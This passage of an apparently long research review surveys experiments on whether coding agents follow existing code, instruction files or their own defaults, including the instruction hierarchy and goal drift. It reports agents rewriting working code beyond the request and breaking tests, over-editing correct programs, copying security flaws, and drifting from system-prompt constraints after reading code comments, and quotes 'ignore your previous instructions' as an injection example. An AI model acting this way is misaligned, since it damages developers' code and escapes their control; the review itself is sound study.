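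The 24 combinations of agent and detail behaved very differently, although the agents look like loose probability matchers in those pooled figures. With one odd file, 13 of the 24 combinations never produced the alternative in 15 runs. An agent that used it at random 17% of the time would have a (5/6)¹⁵, or 6.5%, chance of never producing it, so you would expect only one or two of the 24 combinations to do so.

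Calculating the entropy separately for each combination and then averaging gives 0.37 bits with one odd file and 0.48 with two, both about half of the combined figures. Small samples understate entropy, but only by about 0.05 bits with 15 runs. So a typical agent facing a typical detail produced less variation than the code contained, by either way of counting. The combined output looks varied mainly because the usual answer differed between combinations. The same could be true of other averages that resemble probability matching, including those from the agents on the German wikis.

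In all 13 unanimous combinations, the version that most files used was also the agents' default. Either could explain the result, so the lower variation in the output doesn't show that the majority caused it.

Only the lookup table case separates the effect of the majority pattern from that of the default, because there the default was the lookup table, not the `if` chain. When five of the six endpoints used `if` chains and one used a lookup table, agents wrote lookup tables in 45% of runs, and none of the four agents used `if` chains every time. If they had simply followed the majority, they would have written `if` chains in nearly every run. When all six endpoints used `if` chains, the agents wrote no lookup tables, so a single example that matched the default was apparently enough to bring it back.

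Error handling complicates this account, because the alternative went against the default there too, yet still reached 45% with one odd file. Some details seem easier than others to pick up from one example, but the experiment doesn't show why. Six details are also too few to estimate how much of the difference comes from the default.

The clearest pattern in the data is conditioned variation. When the task files all used one version and the project files all used the other, the program had 1 bit of variation overall and none within either group. The agents matched the task files in 347 of 360 runs when those files held the alternative, and in 347 of 360 when they held the baseline. This behavior resembles that of the adults who learned which nouns took which rare determiner. The result is encouraging for exceptions that cover a whole area of a program, but the two groups were the same size,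 so it doesn't show whether agents would follow the version in one payment file if eleven other files used the other version.

### The same comparisons in open-source programs

A six-endpoint program is very small, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison between local and more distant code in four open-source web programs written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing handlers (the functions that answer requests) to follow one pattern or the other, then had agents add a new endpoint.

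Of 960 error-handling runs, 945 passed the tests and used a recognizable pattern. All 945 followed the local code, and changing the more distant code made no difference.

Agents matched the local handlers less consistently when the handlers' replies were wrapped. When the local handlers returned flat replies, as agents do by default, all 207 working results were flat too. When the local handlers wrapped their replies, only 148 of 210 results were wrapped, and most of the exceptions came from Sonnet. In the Go program, Sonnet wrote a flat reply in all 30 runs, including the 15 in which every rewritten handler, local and distant, returned a wrapped one.

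Sonnet failed to follow the dominant pattern here. This can't be regularization, because Sonnet introduced variation that the handlers didn't have. The result also limits the earlier finding that unanimous precedent reverses a model's defaults. That finding almost always held in the small program, but in a real one the model sometimes kept its default even when the existing code was unanimous.

### A written rule against all the code

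One part of the experiment comes closest to testing whether agents conform "even when told not to". It covers two details, IDs and wrapped replies, and two agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. All six endpoints used the version the researchers didn't want. The task description contained no guidance, a priority rule, a short code example of the wanted version, or both the rule and the example.

The rule for IDs was to return them as text in the new endpoint, and it included the sentence "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers." The example was only `"id": str(task.id)`, with no statement about priority. A run counted as a success if the code passed the tests and used the wanted version.

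| Guidance | Text IDs, Sonnet | Text IDs, GPT-6 Sol | Wrapped reply, Sonnet | Wrapped reply, GPT-6 Sol | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 38 of 60 |
| Priority rule | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 59 of 60 |
| Rule and example | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 60 of 60 |

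The agents followed the rule in nearly every run, even though all the existing code went against it. In this setting, the strong version of the claim, that agents return code to the dominant pattern regardless of instructions, is false.

The example worked perfectly for GPT-6 Sol but unreliably for Sonnet. Zhu and colleagues interpret an example as one more precedent that competes with those in the repository, whereas a stated priority settles the conflict. Sonnet's results on IDs are still odd, because it followed a single text ID in the listing file in 10 of 15 runs but never followed the same code when it appeared in the task description and all six files conflicted with it. A developer who only pastes in a snippet may find that the agent doesn't follow it.

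Agents succeeded in all 60 runs with the rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in all 60 with it in the task description, and in none without a rule. Because both placements succeeded in every run, the data can't rule out a difference of up to about six percentage points between them. In the open-source programs, a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120. Sonnet followed it in all 15 runs in the Go program, where it had disregarded the existing handlers' example even when all of them had been rewritten to use the same wrapped reply.

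The three failures were all Sonnet runs in a single Python program. Sonnet ignored the rule in two of them, and in the third it followed the rule but broke a test. Only two of the 120 runs ignored the rule, but both were among the 15 runs of Sonnet in that program, so a team could have a much higher failure rate than the average.

The rules were also easy to apply. They specified the format of the endpoint the agent was adding, so they clearly covered the case. By contrast, to follow a rule against retrying calls that move money, an agent has to recognize that a renewal moves money. People and models had trouble with this kind of recognition with the classifiers and the restricted adjectives. Every rule also included a phrase giving it precedence. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a plain "return IDs as text", so their results don't show whether that phrase mattered. They also didn't test giving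 a reason for the rule.

### Evidence that instructions can lose

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites an experiment by Camassa and Shiller in which sustained demonstrations in the prompt overrode an explicit instruction. In the paper's own test, one sentence was enough to do this. For that test, researchers told a model to interpret one word as if it were another, showed it a sentence that used the words differently, and measured which word it preferred for completing another sentence. Sentences that supported the opposite substitution reversed the preference the instruction had created.

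This result conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' finding, but it is weak evidence about coding agents. The test used one older model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), measured its next-word probabilities and gave it no chance to reason. Nothing in the instruction gave it priority over what followed, either. Still, the result suggests that a rule that succeeds against six opposing files may not succeed against sixty. Zhu and colleagues never varied the amount of opposing code, so it is unknown whether, or at what point, more of it would make the rule fail.

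Their sessions also contained only one request each, while developers usually make another. *Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025) tracked the effects of instructions and examples into a second request, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well out of date. The instructions and examples opposed the model's own habit of writing long, heavily documented code. In each of 160 sessions, the prompt contained no guidance, an instruction to write the minimum that works, two short functions as examples, or both the instruction and the examples.

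All three kinds of guidance shortened the first version of the program. When Bohr then asked for improvements, the code grew substantially in the sessions with only examples but stayed much more compact in those with the instruction. In both experiments, a written instruction was more dependable than an example alone. However, Bohr's second request came straight after the first, and a rule that holds for two turns may still be lost when the harness summarizes a long session.

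### New code, not old exceptions

Zhu and colleagues scored only what the agent added. If the one odd file used text IDs and the agent changed it to match the others, they would have scored the run the same as one in which the agent left the file alone. The 21% figure therefore measures missed exceptions, and the experiment did not measure overwritten ones.

An experimenter could help fill that gap by taking the runs that began with a single odd task file and comparing that file before and after the session. Even a low rate of changes would be informative, because the task gave the agent no reason to edit those files. But the odd file in these programs wasn't a deliberate exception in the relevant sense, since it had no comment and nothing depended on it. An agent that rewrote it would have done no harm and might have improved the program.

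The rules have the same limitation because they required agents to create an exception. That tests whether agents follow instructions, but leaving someone else's exception in place depends more on restraint.

### What the agents had already been told

In every condition with conflicting files, Zhu and colleagues also asked agents in the task description to follow the conventions of the existing code, because this instruction is common in contribution guidelines. An agent that copied the majority was therefore doing what the researchers asked, so the experiment can't show how much agents copy without being told to.

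The main experiment in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects at a spot where a careless replacement would cause a known memory error. Each of the 20 tasks used two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. The researchers ran both versions with five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

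With no instruction about existing code, the share of secure results was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Asking agents to follow conventions makes them copy more, but they copy a good deal without being asked, including security flaws as well as stylistic choices.

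A general warning against bringing in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, weakened the effect but left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the separate experiment with neighboring applications, the warning about existing code also reduced the benefit of good examples, so the agents seemed to rely less on all existing code rather than separate good from bad. A priority rule may have done so much better because it specifies which choice to make, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

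The same researchers later asked three of the agents two questions about their insecure code, using separate copies of the conversation so that neither question could influence the other. The agents found the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases when asked to review the code for bugs. When asked why they had written it that way, they said in 75% to 79% of cases that they were following another part of the project with a similar flaw. These answers suggest that the agents overrode what they knew rather than misunderstood it, though a request to look for bugs may prompt reasoning that didn't happen while they were writing the code, and an agent's explanation of its own choice doesn't prove what caused it.

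Agents also start each session with instructions from the companies that make them, and several of these favor matching existing code. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes a line from Claude Code's new system prompt (the instructions that come before anything the developer types): "Write code that reads like the surrounding code." The line also mentions comments, naming and idiom, so it is mostly about style. Google more bluntly tells its agent to "rigorously adhere to existing project conventions", according to a copy that simonw posted as *System prompt for Gemini CLI*.

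The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* contains instructions that can conflict. It tells the agent to "Conform to the codebase conventions" and to say why if it must diverge. It also tells the agent to cover all the relevant parts of a program so that behavior stays consistent, which an agent might take as a reason to give every service call the same retries. The next line tells it to preserve intended behavior, which is a reason to leave the payment call alone. A sample prompt in OpenAI's newer *Using GPT-6.2* encourages reusing existing logic but tells the model to preserve behavior that other code relies on before consolidating anything.

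These prompts may not explain Zhu and colleagues' results, because Anthropic's line is for Claude 5 models and OpenAI's Codex prompt is for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the experiment used none of these models. But the prompts make it harder to attribute conformity to the models alone. Codex CLI is open source, so a researcher could delete the line about conventions and rerun the conditions with one odd file. If adoption of the odd version changed, that instruction, which developers never see, would account for part of the pull toward the dominant pattern.

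Developers' own requests can add to that pull. One prompt that Anthropic suggests for Claude Code has the agent study how an existing feature works and then build a new one "the same way". In the example given, the existing feature handles messages from GitHub, and the new one handles messages from Stripe, the payment company.

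## Experiments with written conventions that contradict the code

The priority rules that Zhu and colleagues wrote always specified what they wanted the agent to do. But a rule in a real instruction file can be out of date. It can also be right for most of a program and wrong for one line, like the instruction that all of the shop's service calls retry three times. Broad rules about code are common. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, 74.4% of projects with such files have at least one rule about code conventions or quality.

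### Forty projects with outdated instruction files

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files prescribed one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, CLAUDE.md might prescribe `print` for messages although every module uses Python's logging system. Each project came with passing tests and a request for a new feature. The request described only the feature's behavior, but building it required four or five choices between conventions. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, including how to store amounts of money.

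Every kind of choice appeared in both directions. For example, the written rule called for `print` in some projects, while the existing code used it in others. An agent that relied on its own defaults would therefore have matched the written rule about half the time, and one that copied the existing code would almost never have matched it.

Xu and Wu tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice with an extra sentence of guidance and twice without it, for 320 runs. Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' 720 choices matched the outdated file (86.4% for Claude Code and 93.9% for Codex CLI), and 4.2% matched the code.

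Claude Code mentioned the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but mostly followed CLAUDE.md anyway. In one reply it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", so it treated the working code as the mistake. An agent that reasons this way would also treat a deliberate exception as a mistake.

Codex CLI pointed out the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex CLI had replaced a set of named values with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import the names.

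A written rule can therefore lead an agent to overwrite working code, an effect Zhu and colleagues did not measure. Xu and Wu's counts give little information about small exceptions, though, because a run counted as a rewrite only if it removed at least 20 lines from existing files. Changing `retries=0` to `retries=3` removes only one line. Xu and Wu counted no rewrites by Claude Code, but it could have made changes that small without affecting the count.

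The test projects also contained no exceptions, because their code was uniform and the rule contradicted all of it. In the shop example, a written rule would match eleven calls and contradict one, the payment line. This might make that line look even more like an error, but nobody has tested it.

### One sentence that gives the code precedence

The extra sentence went into the user-level instruction file, which applies to all of a developer's projects. It instructed agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code conflict, and to report each inconsistency in the final reply.

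| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI's choices that matched the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Both agents' choices that matched the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Claude Code replies that named a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI replies that named a conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
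| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

The sentence contains two instructions, and Xu and Wu didn't test them separately. The request to report conflicts probably made little difference to the code Claude Code wrote, since Claude Code was already reporting them. It may have helped Codex CLI by prompting it to compare the file with the code at all.

### A written standard that makes the code worse

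*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference for written rules in a different setup. Each project had a STYLE.md file with ten rules on matters such as rounding money and naming functions. The existing modules contradicted either four of the rules or all ten. Agents then wrote a series of new functions, receiving each task only after finishing the previous one.

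In all 39 trials, which covered two harnesses, the agents followed the written standard wherever it conflicted with the existing code. In some trials, the standard prescribed the worse practice. For example, it required calculating money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, while the existing code used whole cents. The agents' knowledge of good practice didn't lead them to keep the better approach. They never edited the old modules to remove the contradiction.

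In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code followed the outdated file in fewer than half of its choices about money and fewer than half of those about configuration. In the other 14 kinds of choice, both agents usually followed the file. Claude Code made only about two dozen choices of each kind, however. Given that small sample and the floating-point result, the money finding is a poor reason to expect an agent to reject a bad retry rule because money is involved.

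Mohammadi and colleagues also compared a bad standard with no standard, across 30 trials and 3,385 choices. Agents used the better practice in 100% of choices when the standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no standard and only the code showed the better practice, and in 0% when the standard prescribed the worse one. Based on these figures, a team that can't correct an outdated convention would do better to delete it.

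### Outdated commands and paths in real repositories

In both of those experiments, researchers invented the conflicts. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) instead took three outdated lines from active open-source projects. Each line had been correct until somebody moved the code. One gave a command for running tests, one gave the location of a piece of code, and one described how to add a component.

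The researchers set 22 bug-fixing tasks and ran each with the line unchanged, corrected, or deleted. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 732 runs in Claude Code. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| | Outdated line left in place | Line corrected | Line deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
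| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The outdated file location had no effect because none of the tasks required that file. Likewise, the convention "retry all calls" should matter when an agent adds or edits a service call, but not when it fixes a typo on the checkout page.

Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, regardless of the file's contents. When a folder was missing, they usually searched for the new one, which took little extra work. With the outdated test command, Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with that command, its first check of the fix ran no tests, but the shell reported no error, so the check could be mistaken for a pass.

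None of the 732 runs corrected the instruction file, and only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path mentioned the problem in the final reply. The tasks hadn't asked for documentation fixes, but an agent that works around an incorrect line leaves it there for the next session.

### Instruction hierarchy or explicit wording

Xu and Wu attribute their results to the way text reaches the model. Claude Code and Codex CLI put the instruction file in a user message, while existing code arrives as tool output when the agent opens a file. AI companies train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy.

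Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, which ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool output. The model should work down this list. Let B be the set of responses still allowed and C the set that the next source's instructions allow. The new set of allowed responses is

B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B if they don't

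In other words, the model obeys a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one.

Suppose AGENTS.md says that all service calls retry, and the developer asks for the renewal function. Only responses with retries are allowed. If the agent opens the payment file and finds a comment saying that card charges must never retry, no allowed response satisfies the comment, so the model should ignore it. The bare setting `retries=0` doesn't compete with the rule in AGENTS.md, because it isn't an instruction and doesn't rule out any response.

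The training that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues describe also uses conflicting instructions. A high-ranked message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN, while an attacking model writes a lower-ranked message designed to extract it. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the improvement doesn't show how a model weighs a rule against ordinary code. The boundary between information and instructions also isn't always clear. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same email can be mere information in one context and an implied instruction in another.

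Xu and Wu predicted from their explanation that agents would follow an outdated file even after noticing the conflict, and that the precedence sentence would reverse this. Both predictions held, but there is a simpler explanation. Agents may follow explicit rules over existing code, which only shows what somebody wrote before, and the precedence sentence is itself an explicit rule. Distinguishing the two explanations would require putting the identical rule in the instruction file in some runs and in an ordinary file that the agent opens in others. Xu and Wu didn't do this, but other experiments cover parts of the comparison.

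| What contradicted the existing code | How it reached the model | How often agents followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convention in the instruction file (Xu and Wu) | User message | 90.1% of choices |
| Priority rule in the task (Zhu and colleagues) | User message | 59 of 60 runs |
| Code example in the task (Zhu and colleagues) | User message | 38 of 60 runs |
| Rule in STYLE.md (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Apparently tool output | All 39 trials |

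The code example did worse than the priority rule, although both arrived in the same message. STYLE.md had an advantage over the code, although neither harness loads a file of that name automatically and the agent had to open it. If rank alone decided the outcome, neither difference should have appeared, so both results fit the explanation from wording better.

The STYLE.md result is confounded, however. The tasks told agents to reread the file, at least in the comparison with no standard, and that request may have given the file the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues say they can't tell whether authority, written form or reading order caused the result.

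Wording also affects compliance when rank stays the same. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) ended real instruction files with an added rule that agents mark every Python function they added or changed with the comment `# @tracked`. Claude Sonnet 5 complied 71.6% of the time when the rule began "Add the comment", 49.4% when it also gave a reason, 35.6% when it began with "If", and 17.3% when it began with "Never". Claude Opus 5 varied less, from 64.2% to 78.0%. The researchers tried only one sentence of each type, so the gaps may reflect those particular sentences.

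There is also evidence that placement matters. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) put conflicting rules in different places and then swapped them, in 916 runs with nine older models. Rules in project files, system prompts and user requests tied for first, ahead of rules in the descriptions of tools and of skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. Xu and Wu cite this in support of their explanation. But a tool's description is different from the output it returns, and the test didn't include ordinary code. The tie also doesn't fit a strict hierarchy, which would have put system prompts above user requests.

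*Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that the prompt of the Mistral Vibe harness lists seven levels of precedence, so a model could follow that order simply because the prompt states it. The list places a project's AGENTS.md above the user's. A sentence in the user's file saying which rule takes precedence might therefore fail to override an outdated rule in the project's file.

The hierarchy may contribute, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. If an instruction's rank determines whether the agent follows it, a code comment on the payment line should lose to a general rule in AGENTS.md, but the comment might win if explicit wording is what matters.

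### Code comments that wore down an instruction

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested agents with code comments that contradicted an instruction file. They use "goal drift" to mean an agent's gradual departure from the goals in its system prompt. They ran the agents in OpenCode, a harness that puts the instruction file, AGENTS.md, in the system prompt, and gave them 12 tasks in a row under a single constraint. One constraint was to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the constraint, ranging in tone from a colleague's tip to a legal warning.

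When the code contained comments opposing the time-saving constraint, GPT-5 mini broke the constraint more and more often, and from the ninth task it did so in every run. In another experiment, the constraint was to export user data without anonymizing it. GPT-5 mini almost never broke this constraint when the code had no opposing comments, but almost always did when it had them.

This is hard to reconcile with a strict hierarchy of instructions, since comments in files overrode the system prompt. But Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues later trained GPT-5 mini to respect the hierarchy, and a model with that training might follow the system prompt more reliably.

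The drift was mostly toward security and privacy. Comments against those values had much less effect, except that Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal data after reading comments that anonymizing would make the data less useful. This is mildly encouraging for the shop, where a comment about charging customers twice also appeals to preventing harm.

The evidence is narrow. Saebo and colleagues tested three pairs of values, all involving security or privacy, on three small models that are now old, with ten runs per condition. They say it is unknown whether the same would happen with other conflicts, such as readability against performance. A retry setting probably falls between these two kinds of conflict.

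The experiment also can't show that a long session alone weakens a rule, because agents read more opposing comments as they went. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a more neutral test, in which agents in 1,650 Claude Code sessions were told to start each new or changed function with a marker comment that had no bearing on safety. The odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower with each additional function. If compliance started at 90% and its odds fell steadily at that rate, it would be about 84% ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three longer tasks, and McMillan hadn't planned to test for it before noticing it during the analysis.

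In seven trials of up to 96 tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues found no decline in how well agents followed 16 rules that they had read once at the start. The rules stayed in the model's context throughout, so the trials don't cover sessions in which the harness replaces early text with a summary.

McMillan also added a second instruction file that said not to put such comments inside functions. This had no detectable effect on how often agents wrote the marker, so agents can keep following a specific rule even when a more general one contradicts it.

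### When agents copy the code instead

Zhu and colleagues found that agents copied unanimous existing code almost every time, while Xu and Wu's agents matched it in 4.2% of choices. The instructions explain most of the difference. Zhu and colleagues asked agents to follow the existing conventions and didn't mention the detail they were measuring, whereas Xu and Wu's instruction files prescribed conventions that differed from the code. When Xu and Wu added the precedence sentence, which makes much the same request as Zhu and colleagues' instructions, their agents went back to copying the code.

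Agents also copy existing code without being asked to, as they did when C and C++ projects lacked safety checks. The simplest account is that a written instruction usually takes priority if it covers the choice, existing code guides the agent if no instruction does, and the agent uses its default if there is no relevant code either.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on a larger set of rules, and every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed its defaults than it did overall. Defaults therefore still have some influence when an instruction applies.

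Agents can also copy existing code much less than they did for Zhu and colleagues. When Mohammadi and colleagues provided no standard, agents followed the better practice shown in the existing code in only 33% of choices. The request to follow conventions may explain part of the difference. Mohammadi and colleagues don't give separate figures for each convention, so agents may have copied some every time and others never.

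### Two general rules in the shop

The rule "all service calls retry three times" threatens the payment exception in both ways described at the start. When an agent adds the renewal call, the rule would reinforce the eleven ordinary examples. An agent editing the payment file might also "correct" the existing line, as Codex CLI did on a larger scale.

If the team adds Xu and Wu's precedence sentence, it instructs an agent to leave the payment line as it is, because that line is existing code. Codex CLI no longer made its rewrites in any of the 80 runs that included the sentence, so adding it is probably an improvement for the exception already in the program.

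The renewal call differs because each of Xu and Wu's projects used one convention throughout, so "existing code" could mean only one thing. In the shop, it could mean the payment call or the other eleven calls. Zhu and colleagues found that their agent usually copied the nearest code. If the shop's agent does the same and the nearest code is ordinary calls, the sentence may spread retries to a second kind of card charge.

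The sentence could also undermine a good rule. Suppose a team writes in AGENTS.md that calls that move money never retry, but nearly every call in the program does. An agent that compares the two might decide that the documentation and the code disagree, and follow the code. Xu and Wu tested the sentence only where the documentation was wrong, so nobody knows how often it would do damage where the documentation is right. Agents given the sentence are also told to report what they find, so the developer might learn from the final reply that the agent ignored the rule.

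## Experiments on edits that go beyond the request

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Codex CLI rewrote working code to satisfy a written rule. Models also rewrite code that no rule mentions. Researchers call this over-editing, which means changing more code than the task requires. For example, a model asked to improve logging could also set `retries=3` on the shop's payment line.

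### Short functions with small, known repairs

Over-editing is hard to measure on ordinary bugs because nobody knows how small the fix could have been. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) avoided this problem by breaking working code themselves. (This is a different Zhu team from the one that ran the precedent experiments.) They made one or two small changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, to each of 400 Python functions averaging about ten lines, and kept only the functions that then failed their tests. Undoing the changes is the minimal repair, and in half of the functions it changes a single token.

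In one case, correcting one line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60 to check the input, convert data types and handle missing values.

For a broken function C, its minimal repair G and the model's repair M, the researchers define the excess as

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here d is the smallest number of tokens you must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. A model that makes only the minimal repair scores 0.

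Suppose the shop has a 40-token checkout function that contains one wrong operator and also the payment call. Each of these repairs fixes the operator:

| What the model does | d(M, C) | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes the operator | 1/40 = 0.025 | 0 |
| Also adds a 20-token input check | 21/60 = 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Also changes `retries=0` to `retries=3` | 2/40 = 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Also deletes a comment explaining the zero | 1/40 = 0.025 | 0 |

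The last repair scores 0 because the researchers strip comments before comparing. A harmless input check scores 13 times as much as the change that could charge customers twice, so a low score doesn't mean an exception survived.

The measure agrees with developers' judgments of which repairs are faithful. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of them found one repair easier to review, it had the lower excess in 94.8% of cases. When most of them found one more faithful to the original, it had the lower excess in 96.9% of cases. One person checked 100 repairs with high scores and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

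The models differed widely. This table shows six of them with reasoning on, first with a plain request and then with a request to keep the original code. The excess figures cover only repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, asked to keep the code | Tests passed, plain request | Tests passed, asked to keep the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
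| Grok 4.3 | 0.097 | 0.048 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Average of 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

A model would score an excess of 0.195 if it needlessly replaced about 21 tokens in a 110-token function, roughly the average length here. GPT-5.5 fixed most of the functions but had about four times the excess of Opus 4.7. Newer models didn't always have lower excess, since Opus 4.6 scored 0.060, slightly better than Opus 4.7. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the table is better evidence of how much models can differ than of today's rates.

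### Asking the model to keep the original code

The plain request ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This addition reduced excess editing in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, by about a third on average. Models also passed slightly more tests with it.

About two thirds of the excess remained. The word "complete" in the request may account for part of it, since the function has nothing missing. Both versions contain that word, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it could have raised both scores.

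Stricter wording worked better on Qwen3-14B, the only model on which the researchers tried several wordings. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the extra clause, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The share of working repairs stayed at about 80% with all four. A three-line limit wouldn't necessarily help the shop, though, because fixing the operator and adding the retries changes only two lines.

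An instruction to keep as much code as possible also leaves the model to decide what has to change. If it mistakes `retries=0` for a second bug, it can change the line and still follow the instruction. The priority rules in the precedent experiments left less to the model's judgment.

Zhu, Lim and Kan sent their requests to the models without a coding harness. According to *Harness Engineering*, Claude Code's built-in prompt tells the agent not to refactor code or make "improvements" beyond the request, while another harness, Pi, leaves such policies to its users. The same model might therefore over-edit less in Claude Code than in Pi, given the same request.

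More reasoning didn't reliably help. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared but slightly increased it for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 added noticeably more complicated control flow when it reasoned. With the request to keep the code, reasoning made Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more faithful and DeepSeek V3.2 less so. Larger models weren't consistently better either. In one family, Qwen2.5-Coder, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 in the 32-billion one, although the larger models generally fixed more functions. (The researchers also trained small models to make smaller edits.)

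Models over-edited most when the bug was in a slice, an expression that selects part of a list. The average excess for these bugs was 0.353, even though models fixed them more often than the other kinds that led to large edits. The researchers suggest that a small error like this makes the surrounding code look unreliable, as if somebody had forgotten to check the input, for example. A payment call with no retries could give the same impression.

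### Repairs to code that already worked

Every function in that benchmark had a real bug. Models also propose fixes for correct programs, which is closer to an agent mistaking a deliberate exception for an error. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 406 fixes that models proposed after wrongly rejecting a correct program. Of these, 335 still passed the tests, 50 failed and 21 didn't run, so 17.5% did detectable harm. Excluding programs that later turned out to have defects raised the share to 28.9% but left only 121 fixes.

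A fix can pass the tests and still do harm. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a model had to repair a program that decodes messages from tracking devices. The correct repair was one check that enough data remained to read. The model added six checks, and one of them could make the program read part of a timestamp as the device's status. The tests still passed because none of them used an incomplete message. The shop's tests could miss a wrongly added retry in the same way.

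Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two models repeatedly look for bugs in the same C++ programs. Each time, the model saw the current code but none of its history, much like an agent starting a new session. In runs that began with correct programs and always used the model's most likely output, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke correct programs in 29.3% of rounds when it could fix only one supposed bug at a time, and in 16.5% when it rewrote the whole file. Some runs ended in a loop in which the model kept making and undoing the same changes.

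The researchers suggest that the difference arises because a model often tends toward one of the many correct ways to write a program. When it rewrites the whole file, it can produce that version consistently. When it makes one small edit at a time, it has to work within somebody else's version and may mistake unfamiliar choices for bugs. This matters for exceptions because agents often edit by replacing small blocks of code. However, the explanation is only a hypothesis, and both models are small and old.

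In the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied its judgment that code had a bug. When they suppressed this activity, the model stopped editing, so it left all the correct programs intact but fixed none of the broken ones. A general reluctance to edit therefore preserves mistakes as well as deliberate exceptions.

### Restructuring that nobody asked for

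*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an issue called for removing three lines of unused code and the agent changed 16,881 lines across 89 files.

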